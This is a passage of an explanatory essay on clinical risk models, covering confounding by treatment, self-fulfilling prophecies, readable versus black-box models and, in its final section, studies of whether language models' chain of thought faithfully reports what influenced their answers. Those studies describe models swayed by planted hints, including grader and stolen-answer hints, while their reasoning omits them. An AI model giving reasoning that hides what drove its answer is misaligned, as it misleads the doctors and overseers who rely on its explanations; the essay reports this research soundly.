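This is confounding by treatment, a misleading pattern that arises when doctors treat sicker or higher-risk patients differently. It can also make a useful treatment look harmful. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the medicine entry to "no", the predicted risk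 drops to 8%. Stopping the medicine for that reason would be a mistake, because doctors had most likely prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model leaves out.

### What the pneumonia researchers assumed

The pneumonia researchers knew that their database contained only hospital patients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wrote in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that using the predictions to choose between home and hospital therefore meant assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had already listed the same assumption as a limitation of the rule-learning program.

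The ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random. Cooper and colleagues thought this would be unethical, because it would send home some severely ill patients whom any doctor would have admitted. They proposed instead to randomise which doctors could see the model's predictions, and then compare how patients did under the two groups of doctors.

A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), used better data, from 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. Besides death, it counted admission to intensive care with respiratory failure, shock or a cardiac arrest as a bad outcome, even if the patient recovered. This removes part of the asthma problem. Patients whom intensive care had rescued no longer looked low-risk, but patients whom doctors had put there as a precaution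 still could.

The best model, a neural network, recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent only 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The researchers estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The researchers assumed they would have done equally well, citing a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That trial is better evidence than any accuracy score, but it tested a different model.

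### Risk under usual care and risk under a chosen treatment

An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among past patients with features X, whatever treatment they received. A doctor choosing a treatment needs E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X], the average outcomes if all such patients received the treatment and if none did. For patients with asthma in the invented hospital, E[Y | X] and E[Y(1) | X] are both 5%, while E[Y(0) | X] is 30%.

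Even an accurate prediction of patients' risk without treatment may not show whom to treat. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes choosing people by their baseline risk from choosing them by how much the treatment would change their outcome. Suppose a treatment would lower one patient's risk of death from 40% to 38% and another's from 15% to 5%. If a hospital has only one dose and gives it to the patient at higher risk, it reduces that patient's risk by 2 percentage points when it could have reduced the other's by 10.

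Developers usually handle past treatment in one of three ways, and van Geloven and colleagues find problems with all of them. They may include it as a feature, as in the New Zealand model. They may use data only from patients who received the treatment, or only from those who didn't. In a review of 58 studies of patients on heart-lung bypass machines, every study had used only patients who were put on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Or developers may ignore treatment altogether. QRISK3, the successor to the QRISK2 heart-risk model mentioned earlier, doesn't account for some people in its records starting statins later. A person may therefore get a low predicted risk because similar people took statins, even though doctors use the prediction to decide whether she needs them.

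To estimate the risk under a chosen treatment from ordinary records, researchers have to make three assumptions, which *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) sets out:

- **Consistency.** The treatment is well defined, and the outcome in the record of someone who received it is the outcome that choosing it for her would have produced.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
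- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how well they would have done with or without it.

The invented hospital has no overlap, because every patient with asthma went to intensive care. Suppose ten of them hadn't, and one of the ten died. The death rate for patients with asthma outside intensive care would be 10%, but this could be much lower than the rate if none of the patients with asthma had gone there. Doctors may have kept those ten out because they looked well, without recording how they looked. A statistician can check the records for overlap, but can't tell from the records alone whether doctors relied on something they didn't record.

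A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns treatment at random. Van Geloven and colleagues say that ordinary predictive methods can estimate the risk under each treatment option only from trial data. But most trials are small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

### London's reply

Alex London, who argues for judging medical models by tests rather than explanations, thinks the asthma story doesn't show that models need to be readable. People who call the model biased assume it was supposed to estimate each patient's risk before any treatment. Hospital records can't provide that estimate for any patient, with or without asthma, because every outcome depends partly on the care the patient received. If the question is who will die under standard care, the model is right to rank patients with asthma as safer. London concludes that hospitals should first work out which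 questions they can answer with a set of records.

London seems right that the model's figure of 5% wasn't the mistake. Caruana partly agrees, since he accepts that the unedited model would suit a health insurer. But the researchers had trained it to help decide who could be treated at home, using records that couldn't show who would be safe there, so it would be too generous to call this the misuse of a sound model.

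London also says that with more information about treatment, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This is true only if some patients with asthma had missed intensive care for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival. In the invented hospital, even a program with data on every treatment would have no such cases to learn from.

He suggests that hospitals could use the model to find patients who might benefit from more than standard care. Van Geloven and colleagues are more cautious. A high risk under current care shows that a patient is in danger, but the model provides no information about whether more aggressive treatment would help her.

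A harder problem for London is that the hospital might discover its mistake too late. A test on past patients would not reveal it, because the prediction of 5% matches the records perfectly. The trial that London wants would reveal it, but in the invented hospital about 25 more patients would die for every 100 patients with asthma sent home. Someone who read the asthma rule beforehand could have prevented those deaths.

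### Whether reading a model reveals the problem

The rule was only that asthma lowers risk. Readers could see the danger only if they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse and that hospitals sent patients with both to intensive care. Otherwise, they might have taken the rule as good news.

Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers had a lower risk of dying of COVID-19 after the model accounted for other features. The result was easy to read, and the study's researchers warned against treating it as cause and effect, but policymakers at first did so. France almost excluded smokers from its measures to protect people at high risk.

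A likely explanation is that the model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so some of the harm from smoking was counted as harm from lung disease. Non-smokers with lung disease are also more likely to have some other cause for it, such as a genetic weakness. If that cause makes COVID-19 more dangerous, comparing them with smokers who have lung disease would make smoking look safer than it is. Readers could not detect either problem from the number for smoking alone.

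Readers are also likely to miss a misleading pattern that matches their expectations. Suppose intensive care had lowered the risk for patients with asthma only to 12%. The model would show asthma raising the risk slightly, from 10% to 12%, and few doctors would object. If the hospital treated patients at home whenever their predicted risk was below 15%, those with asthma would again face a risk of 30%.

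Expert knowledge can reveal the problem even without a readable model. Cooper and colleagues could state the doubtful assumption about home treatment because they knew their database contained only hospital patients. Doctors could also go through the features and ask which groups had received special care. With a readable model, they can see where to look first, as happened with chest pain and chronic lung disease, but they still need to know how hospitals treated those patients.

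### Models that do harm and still look accurate

If the invented hospital kept checking its asthma model, it would soon find that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% were dying. For some harmful models, the AUC would not reveal a problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit.

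Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the fast-growing group but makes no difference in the slow-growing group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
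| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The hospital has caused 20 extra deaths, and its model now ranks patients better because the patients the model predicted would do badly are doing even worse, which makes them easier to tell apart from the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

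Their proofs cover a simple case with one treatment and a model that uses one yes-or-no feature. Before adopting the model, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only one of the two groups defined by the feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats the group with the better outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. Using the model does harm if the hospital stops treating a group that benefited, or starts treating a group that the treatment makes worse.

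Since only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

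The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The asthma example fits the third if we count hospital admission as the treatment, and the AUC of a model based on asthma alone would fall from 0.53 to 0.41. The last row covers the earlier problem that successful warnings look like mistakes, which could lead a hospital to abandon a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has adopted a model without proper testing, but don't recommend it as a substitute for that testing.

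Checking calibration doesn't show whether a model helps patients either. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has changed no one's treatment, or has changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes didn't depend on it. A model that helps patients must therefore become less well calibrated. In the radiotherapy example, survival for patients with fast-growing tumours would be 20% instead of the predicted 40%. This might worry the hospital, but the hospital could also conclude that its patients had become sicker and update the model to predict 20%. Doctors would then have even more reason to withhold a treatment that would double these patients' chances of survival.

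This problem can arise whether or not people can understand the model. "Give radiotherapy if the tumour is growing slowly" is a very simple rule. Validating the model at other hospitals before adopting it would not help either if those hospitals had also treated everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse.

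### Predicting the result of a treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to first state which treatment decision a model is meant to support, and then to predict the risk under each option. They call these predictions "predictions under interventions". A model that predicts only the risk under current care could still help patients plan or help staff offer psychological support.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies the idea to preventive treatment, using the records of 4 million people in Britain. One of its models represents a treatment by its effect on risk factors the model already uses. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk by the amount the lower pressure implies. A doctor can then compare several treatments and repeat the prediction at later visits. This flexibility made the calibration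 worse at first, with an error of 0.005 on a standard index, but a second version reduced the error to 0.001. Both errors are small, but the method assumes that the causal structure is known. If a drug also works in a way the developers left out, good calibration on past patients may not reveal the omission.

Developers can also improve the predictions for each treatment option without making it easier to choose between them. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that several recent methods compare sequences of treatments but do not choose one when resources are limited. Someone still has to weigh longer survival against the cost and burden of more treatment.

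To find out whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, much as Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997. A hospital that can't run a trial may be able to learn something from its own treatment threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are very similar, but only one group gets the treatment, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to hospitals that keep updating their models. The extended method calculates the score each new patient would have received from earlier versions of the model, and compares that patient with past patients who had similar scores. The estimate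 applies only to patients near the threshold, so it would reveal little about patients to whom a model had wrongly given a very low risk score.

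## Does a readable model predict less well?

Rudin and Alex London disagree about what to do when a black box predicts better than a readable model. People also disagree about how often that happens.

Rudin calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. She limits the claim to data with meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or number of prior offences. On such data, she says, complicated and simple models usually perform about equally well once the features are properly prepared. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues built a readable score themselves, but they write in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) that black boxes often do better because they can exploit complicated relationships between features.

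These views conflict less than they seem to, because readable models can often lose accuracy without always having to. A hospital needs to know how much accuracy a readable model is likely to lose on the kind of data the hospital has.

### Reading a model to improve the data

Most comparisons give every algorithm the same table of records and train each one once. Rudin objects that analysts don't work like this. They train a model, notice something odd, fix the data or the features, and train again. A readable model makes odd patterns easier to notice, so after a few rounds its developers may have better data than a team with a black box. Better data can matter more than a better algorithm.

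The intensive-care cards described earlier went through one round of this process. When Zhu and colleagues let their program, GroupFasterRisk, choose points freely, it assigned a lower risk to patients with a coma score of 3, the lowest possible, than to patients with a score of 6. The pattern was in the records, but it contradicts medical knowledge. They then required the risk to move in only one direction as the coma score increased, and did the same for three other measurements. At other hospitals, this raised the AUC of the 10-variable card from 0.840 to 0.844, and that of the 15-variable card from 0.857 to 0.859. The gains are tiny, but the corrected cards predicted at least as well as the originals.

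The data can matter far more than the type of model. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American telephone survey. With all 39 features, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. But one feature was an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and another was a chest scan, which people may have had because of their heart attack. When the researchers removed these two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and the best and worst models differed by only 0.0045.

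This supports Rudin's view that the data matter more than the algorithm, but not her view that people need a readable model to improve the data. Before training any model, Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted the features by how likely they were to reveal the answer. Their better data also produced a lower AUC, so a team that judged each round by its AUC would have put the two features back.

### The Rashomon set

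Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect good simple models. Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models f of some kind F whose error L is within a small tolerance θ of the best model's:

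{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

Here f\* is the best model. GroupFasterRisk gives users a small sample of this set, since it keeps only cards whose penalty is close to the lowest it has found.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose one in every thousand models of some kind is in the set, and 5,000 models of that kind are short enough to read. If the short models are a random sample of that kind, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. If only one model in a million is in the set, the chance is about 0.5%.

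Noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of near-best models. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of patients and a simpler one is wrong about 20%. If unforeseeable events, such as a sudden infection, then reverse 30% of the outcomes at random, the first model will be wrong about 34% of patients and the simpler one about 38%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so with a tolerance of 5 points the simpler model would now be in the set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) adds that analysts switch to simpler kinds of model because complicated ones overfit noisy records, and that a larger share of the simpler models are close to the best. Medical data are often noisy in this sense, because whether a patient dies depends on many things that nobody recorded.

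The argument assumes that simple models are spread widely among the others, which may be false. In the earlier example of two medicines that kill patients who take exactly one of them, every model that adds up separate effects would fail. The argument also assumes that someone can find the simple model, which may take a very long search, and that the hospital can accept the tolerance. Models with the same error on past records can also make different predictions for new patients. The Rashomon set is a good reason to look for a simple model, but the only way to know how well that model predicts is to test it.

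### Predicting deaths in hospital

Zhu and colleagues built their cards from the records of one hospital in Boston, then tested them on roughly 109,000 intensive-care patients from other American hospitals.

| Model | Variables | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
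| APACHE IV | 142 | 0.871 |

The 40-variable card comes within 0.007 of APACHE IV with 102 fewer variables. APACHE IV is a long statistical formula, not a black box like a neural network, so this mostly shows that a model can be much shorter without losing much accuracy. APACHE IV's length also makes it harder to use. The researchers couldn't calculate it for the Boston patients because it needs the reason for admission, which was hard to extract from those records.

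APACHE IV also predicted too many deaths at the other hospitals, where the actual number was about 72% of what it predicted. The cards predicted about the right number, but they had an advantage because Zhu and colleagues had recalibrated them using 2,000 patients from those hospitals.

The comparison with black-box models used the Boston records. A random forest with about a million parameters had the highest AUC. The GroupFasterRisk cards came close with at most 82 parameters, and the 40-variable card averaged an AUC of 0.858. Since this test used the original hospital's patients, it doesn't show whether the forest would still have the highest AUC at other hospitals.

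The amount of data made a larger difference than any of this. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 15-variable card only on Boston's 3,505 sepsis patients, its AUC for sepsis patients elsewhere was 0.720, compared with 0.783 when they trained it on all patients.

*Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways to predict death within 90 days, using almost 125,000 emergency admissions to Singapore General Hospital. The models were scored by the C-index, a version of the AUC that also takes into account when each patient died. Some of the models were boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

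| Model | Features | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (DeepSurv) | 60 | 0.893 |
| Boosted trees | 60 | 0.891 |
| Boosted trees | 16 | 0.880 |
| Weighted sum (Cox model) | 60 | 0.879 |
| Point score | 16 | 0.867 |

Wang and colleagues consider all the models satisfactory, but the network's lead of 0.026 over the point score is unlikely to be chance, since the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Some of the lead comes from using more features, because the boosted trees also lost 0.011 when limited to 16 features. The program that built the score, AutoScore-Survival, may explain some of the rest, since Zhu and colleagues found that cards from the related program AutoScore were less accurate than their own at every length. In a second, much smaller test on Asian patients in an American database, the network scored 0.794 and a seven-feature point score 0.788, but the intervals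 were too wide to show which was more accurate.

A much larger gap appears in Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025), *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*. Their boosted trees predict each day whether an intensive-care patient in Mannheim will die within 48 hours. Their AUC was 0.886, compared with 0.773 for SAPS II and 0.719 for SOFA. The word "interpretable" in the title refers to SHAP values the team calculated afterwards, so the model is still a black box.

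This result is weak evidence about whether readable models predict less well. The trees had at least 131 features and were trained for this task in this hospital, while the two older scores use a few measurements and come from the 1990s. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues found, with a close variant of SOFA, that new cut-offs and points alone can make an old score much more accurate. A fair test would compare a new black box with a new readable model trained on the same records.

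### Wider comparisons

Two studies made that comparison for other outcomes.

| Study | Outcome | Black box | Readable model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack, 37 features | 0.8439 | 0.8430 | 0.0009 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack, all 39 features | 0.8933 | 0.8927 | 0.0006 |
| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues | High risk of falling in hospital | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

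In the first two rows, the readable model is an additive model and the black box is CatBoost, a program for boosted trees. In the third, the readable model is a point score. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405 with the 37 features. Survey questions such as "how is your general health?" already sum up a great deal about a person, which may leave little for a complicated model to add. The people had already survived their heart attacks and knew about them, so the study doesn't show how well any of the models would predict a future one.

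The fall-risk study has the larger gap and the more doubtful outcome measure. Falls are rare, and nurses take precautions with patients who seem likely to fall, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues predicted whether a hospital stay was high risk instead of whether the patient fell. They mostly counted a stay as high risk if nurses had repeatedly taken at least six special precautions, such as bed alarms, within three days. By this rule, 108 of the 498 stays in which someone fell counted as low risk. The readable score gives no points for a fall in the six months before admission, though the hospitals' existing tool gives five. The black box's lead may therefore come partly from predicting what nurses do.

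Another comparison, by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models. Billa and colleagues consider it strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The gap can also be very large. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On a hand-gesture dataset with 32 numerical features, boosted trees scored 0.638, a single decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. But on a credit dataset, boosted trees scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. A single measurement of movement probably means little until a model combines it with others, whereas a person's debts are informative by themselves.

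Elhadri and colleagues didn't include additive models, so they may overstate how much worse readable models predict. Their own neural network scored 0.634 on the gestures, and they call it fully interpretable because a short rule describes each of its internal features. But each prediction used 32 of those features on average, and the rules described only some of the cases that activated them. They acknowledge that the rules are partly a post hoc explanation.

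### Choosing among readable models

The answer can depend on which readable model is tested. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, and their results show that it can be unfair to judge all readable models by one method. They tested no black boxes, so their results can't show whether readable models predict less well.

For predicting quantities, additive models did best, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain weighted sums were among the worst. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will die, additive models had a slight advantage, and most of the others were hard to tell apart in performance. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which model would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size and the number of features. This worked for quantities but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes. A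 hospital that wants to predict deaths should therefore try several readable models before it concludes that it needs a black box.

They also compared ordinary decision trees with the optimal trees that GOSDT builds. The optimal trees were smaller and about as accurate, but took roughly a hundred times longer to build.

### What a gap of 0.01 or 0.03 means for patients

An AUC gap of 0.01 means that the better model correctly ranks one more pair of patients in every hundred. But doctors respond to alarms rather than choosing between pairs of patients.

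Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die, and a hospital sets each model's alarm to go off for 90 of the 900 survivors. If the risk scores of the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC determines how many of the 100 dying patients will also set off the alarm.

| AUC | Alarms for the 100 who will die | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 62 | 90 |
| 0.86 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.84 | 55 | 90 |

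A gap of 0.01 means two or three missed warnings for every 100 deaths, and a gap of 0.03 means about seven. If doctors could save one in ten of the patients they were warned about, the larger gap would lead to about seven more deaths per 10,000 patients. London would be right to treat those deaths as a reason not to use the readable model.

A hospital can also use a better model to reduce false alarms. In the fall-risk study, the new readable score beat the existing tool by 0.05. When both were set to catch 95% of high-risk patients, the new score wrongly flagged 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the existing tool.

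Other decisions can matter more than the choice of model. In Mannheim, an alarm set to go off at a predicted risk of 20% caught 44% of the patient-days that came shortly before a death, with about one alarm every two days in a ten-bed unit. Lowering the threshold to 2.1% caught 86%, but raised the number of alarms to about three a day. When Britsch and colleagues tested the same model on patients in Boston, its AUC fell by 0.027, about the same as the gap between the point score and the neural network in Singapore. A hospital that buys a black box from elsewhere for an extra 0.02 of AUC could easily lose that advantage when it uses the model on its own patients.

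A small AUC gap can also hide a serious calibration problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues first trained most of their models with extra weight on missed heart attacks. The AUCs were fine, but the predicted risks were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average. Training the additive model without those weights cut the error to about 0.3 points. The problem was unrelated to whether people could read the model.

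### Foundation models for tables

The newest alternatives to readable models are foundation models for tables. Developers train a large neural network in advance on many datasets, often artificial ones. A hospital can then give the network its past records and a new patient's features, and get a prediction without training a model of its own.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two of them on the heart-attack data. TabICL, which could use all the training records at once, had an AUC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8430 for the additive model. TabPFN v2, which they gave only samples of 10,000 records, scored 0.8395. Both TabICL and TabPFN v2 were well calibrated without adjustment. But TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. Newer versions may do better. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) report in *Interpretable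 Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that TabPFN-2.5 can handle 50,000 records and matches combinations of models that take four hours to tune.

Miftachov and colleagues also changed the last step of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If the model gave a patient a 23% risk of death, her doctor could look up which past patients had the most weight in that prediction and how many of them had died. On 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. The doctor still couldn't see how the network computed the similarity between those patients and hers, so only the last step is readable.

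Foundation models for health records may be harder to match, since they can use the order and timing of thousands of events that a table reduces to a few totals. None of the comparisons above tested one against a readable model.

### Images, heart tracings and notes

Rudin's claim about meaningful features doesn't extend to raw images or signals. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, consists of 60,000 voltages. No doctor could say what the 31,407th voltage should contribute to a patient's risk, because its meaning depends on where it falls in the heartbeat. An additive model with a curve for each voltage would be unreadable and inaccurate. Photographs have the same problem, since a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture and no single pixel indicates it.

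People can turn an electrocardiogram into meaningful features by measuring the heart rate or the length of each part of the beat. A readable model can use those measurements, but it loses any patterns that nobody thought to measure. The network in the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts may have relied on such patterns.

Doctors' notes are easier to convert because people can read them and name the facts they contain. Zhu and colleagues needed the reason for admission for APACHE IV. The Boston notes may well have contained it, but the researchers knew of no method shown to extract it reliably. With such a method, a point score could use the extracted reason like any other finding.

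A hospital could also add a network's output to a readable model as one more feature. A point card might give 6 points for an electrocardiogram that the network rates as high-risk, alongside 7 for age and 9 for being on a ventilator. The doctor could see how much the electrocardiogram added to her patient's score and ignore those points if she distrusted them, but she still wouldn't know why the network rated it as high-risk.

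## Can the reasoning of neural networks and language models be read?

A doctor can ask a language model for a patient's risk and the reasons for it. A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text, one word or part of a word at a time. Given the record of the 71-year-old woman in intensive care, it might write a paragraph about her kidneys and low blood pressure, then give a risk of 23%. Many doctors would find this easier to follow than a chart of Shapley values. But the same network could write an equally fluent paragraph in support of 5%, so the fluency of the explanation is not evidence that those findings produced the 23%.

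### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the stated reasons include it. Suppose the doctor adds a note to the woman's record that a senior consultant expects her to recover, and the model's estimate falls to 10%. If the written reasoning covers only her kidneys and blood pressure, it leaves out a cause of the new estimate.

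Reasoning models write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether the chain of thought acknowledges what influenced the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, and when a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little, then stopped helping.

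Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and all the hints pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. One kind of hint just reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five kinds were influential in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total.

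Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. In the second, a program counted reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
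|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The professor's opinion is the closest of these to a consultant's note in a patient's record. The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified it as openly relying on his opinion only about half the time. A doctor reading such reasoning would see the consultant's name but could still think the model had based its estimate on the blood tests.

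Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size explained very little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young thinks one reason is that the new hints were more explicit. A hospital can't look up how faithful a model's reasoning is in general, because the result depends on the hint, its wording and the judge.

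Many users see only the final answer and not the chain of thought. A rough keyword search found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a mismatch between the two texts in 55.4% of 10,506 cases from the same 12 models. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Instead, they may leave it out because the instructions asked them to pick one answer and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a doctor who wants to know what influenced the model would do better to read the chain of thought.

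Not everyone accepts the hint test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". For example, the consultant's opinion might lead the model to look again at the woman's urine output, which might then lower the estimate. Reasoning that mentioned only the urine output would be incomplete but not made up.

A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to have little to do with its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares reasoning texts in which a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that reached the same conclusion, and mostly differed only at the end. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

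### Taking away the stated reasons

A different test removes a model's stated reasons from the question to see whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. Each model chose an answer and listed clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

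One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It listed her unusual features as a reason, but its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the jaw and the palate from the question. The answer changed when they deleted the heart defect.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that most of the stated reasons are rationalisations. That seems too strong, because a diagnosis supported by five findings can easily stay the same when one is removed. The San Diego tree would also fail their test for the man of 70, who stays at high risk whichever single finding the doctor changes.

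This may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox, in which deleting a concept changed correct answers 21% of the time and incorrect ones 40% of the time. They suspect the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. But the clues to an easy diagnosis often overlap, so deleting one may not change the answer, and a model that only slightly favours a wrong answer will change it after almost any edit.

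Some concepts may also have passed the test only because deleting them changed the question's wording. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing any facts, the models gave the same answer only 49% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. In the newborn's case, one of three rewordings changed the diagnosis.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning instead of the question. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which Afolabi and colleagues delete one step of a model's medical reasoning at a time and count the step as a cause only if the prediction changes. The review adds that a checklist of good clinical reasoning can't replace such experiments, because a model's reasons can be complete and medically correct without having produced its answer.

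### Stated reasons for a risk of death

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied reasons for predictions about intensive-care patients. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so they asked the model whether the patient would die and used the probability of "yes" as the risk. GPT-OSS-120B's risks were spread out when it answered at once, but when it reasoned first, all 3,228 patients got a risk below 0.02% or above 99.98%.

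In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", which left almost no doubt about the next word. The written reasoning did affect the answer, but it made it worse. A doctor can't use such extreme risk estimates to decide which of two patients to see first, and a patient whose real risk is 23% would never be given that figure.

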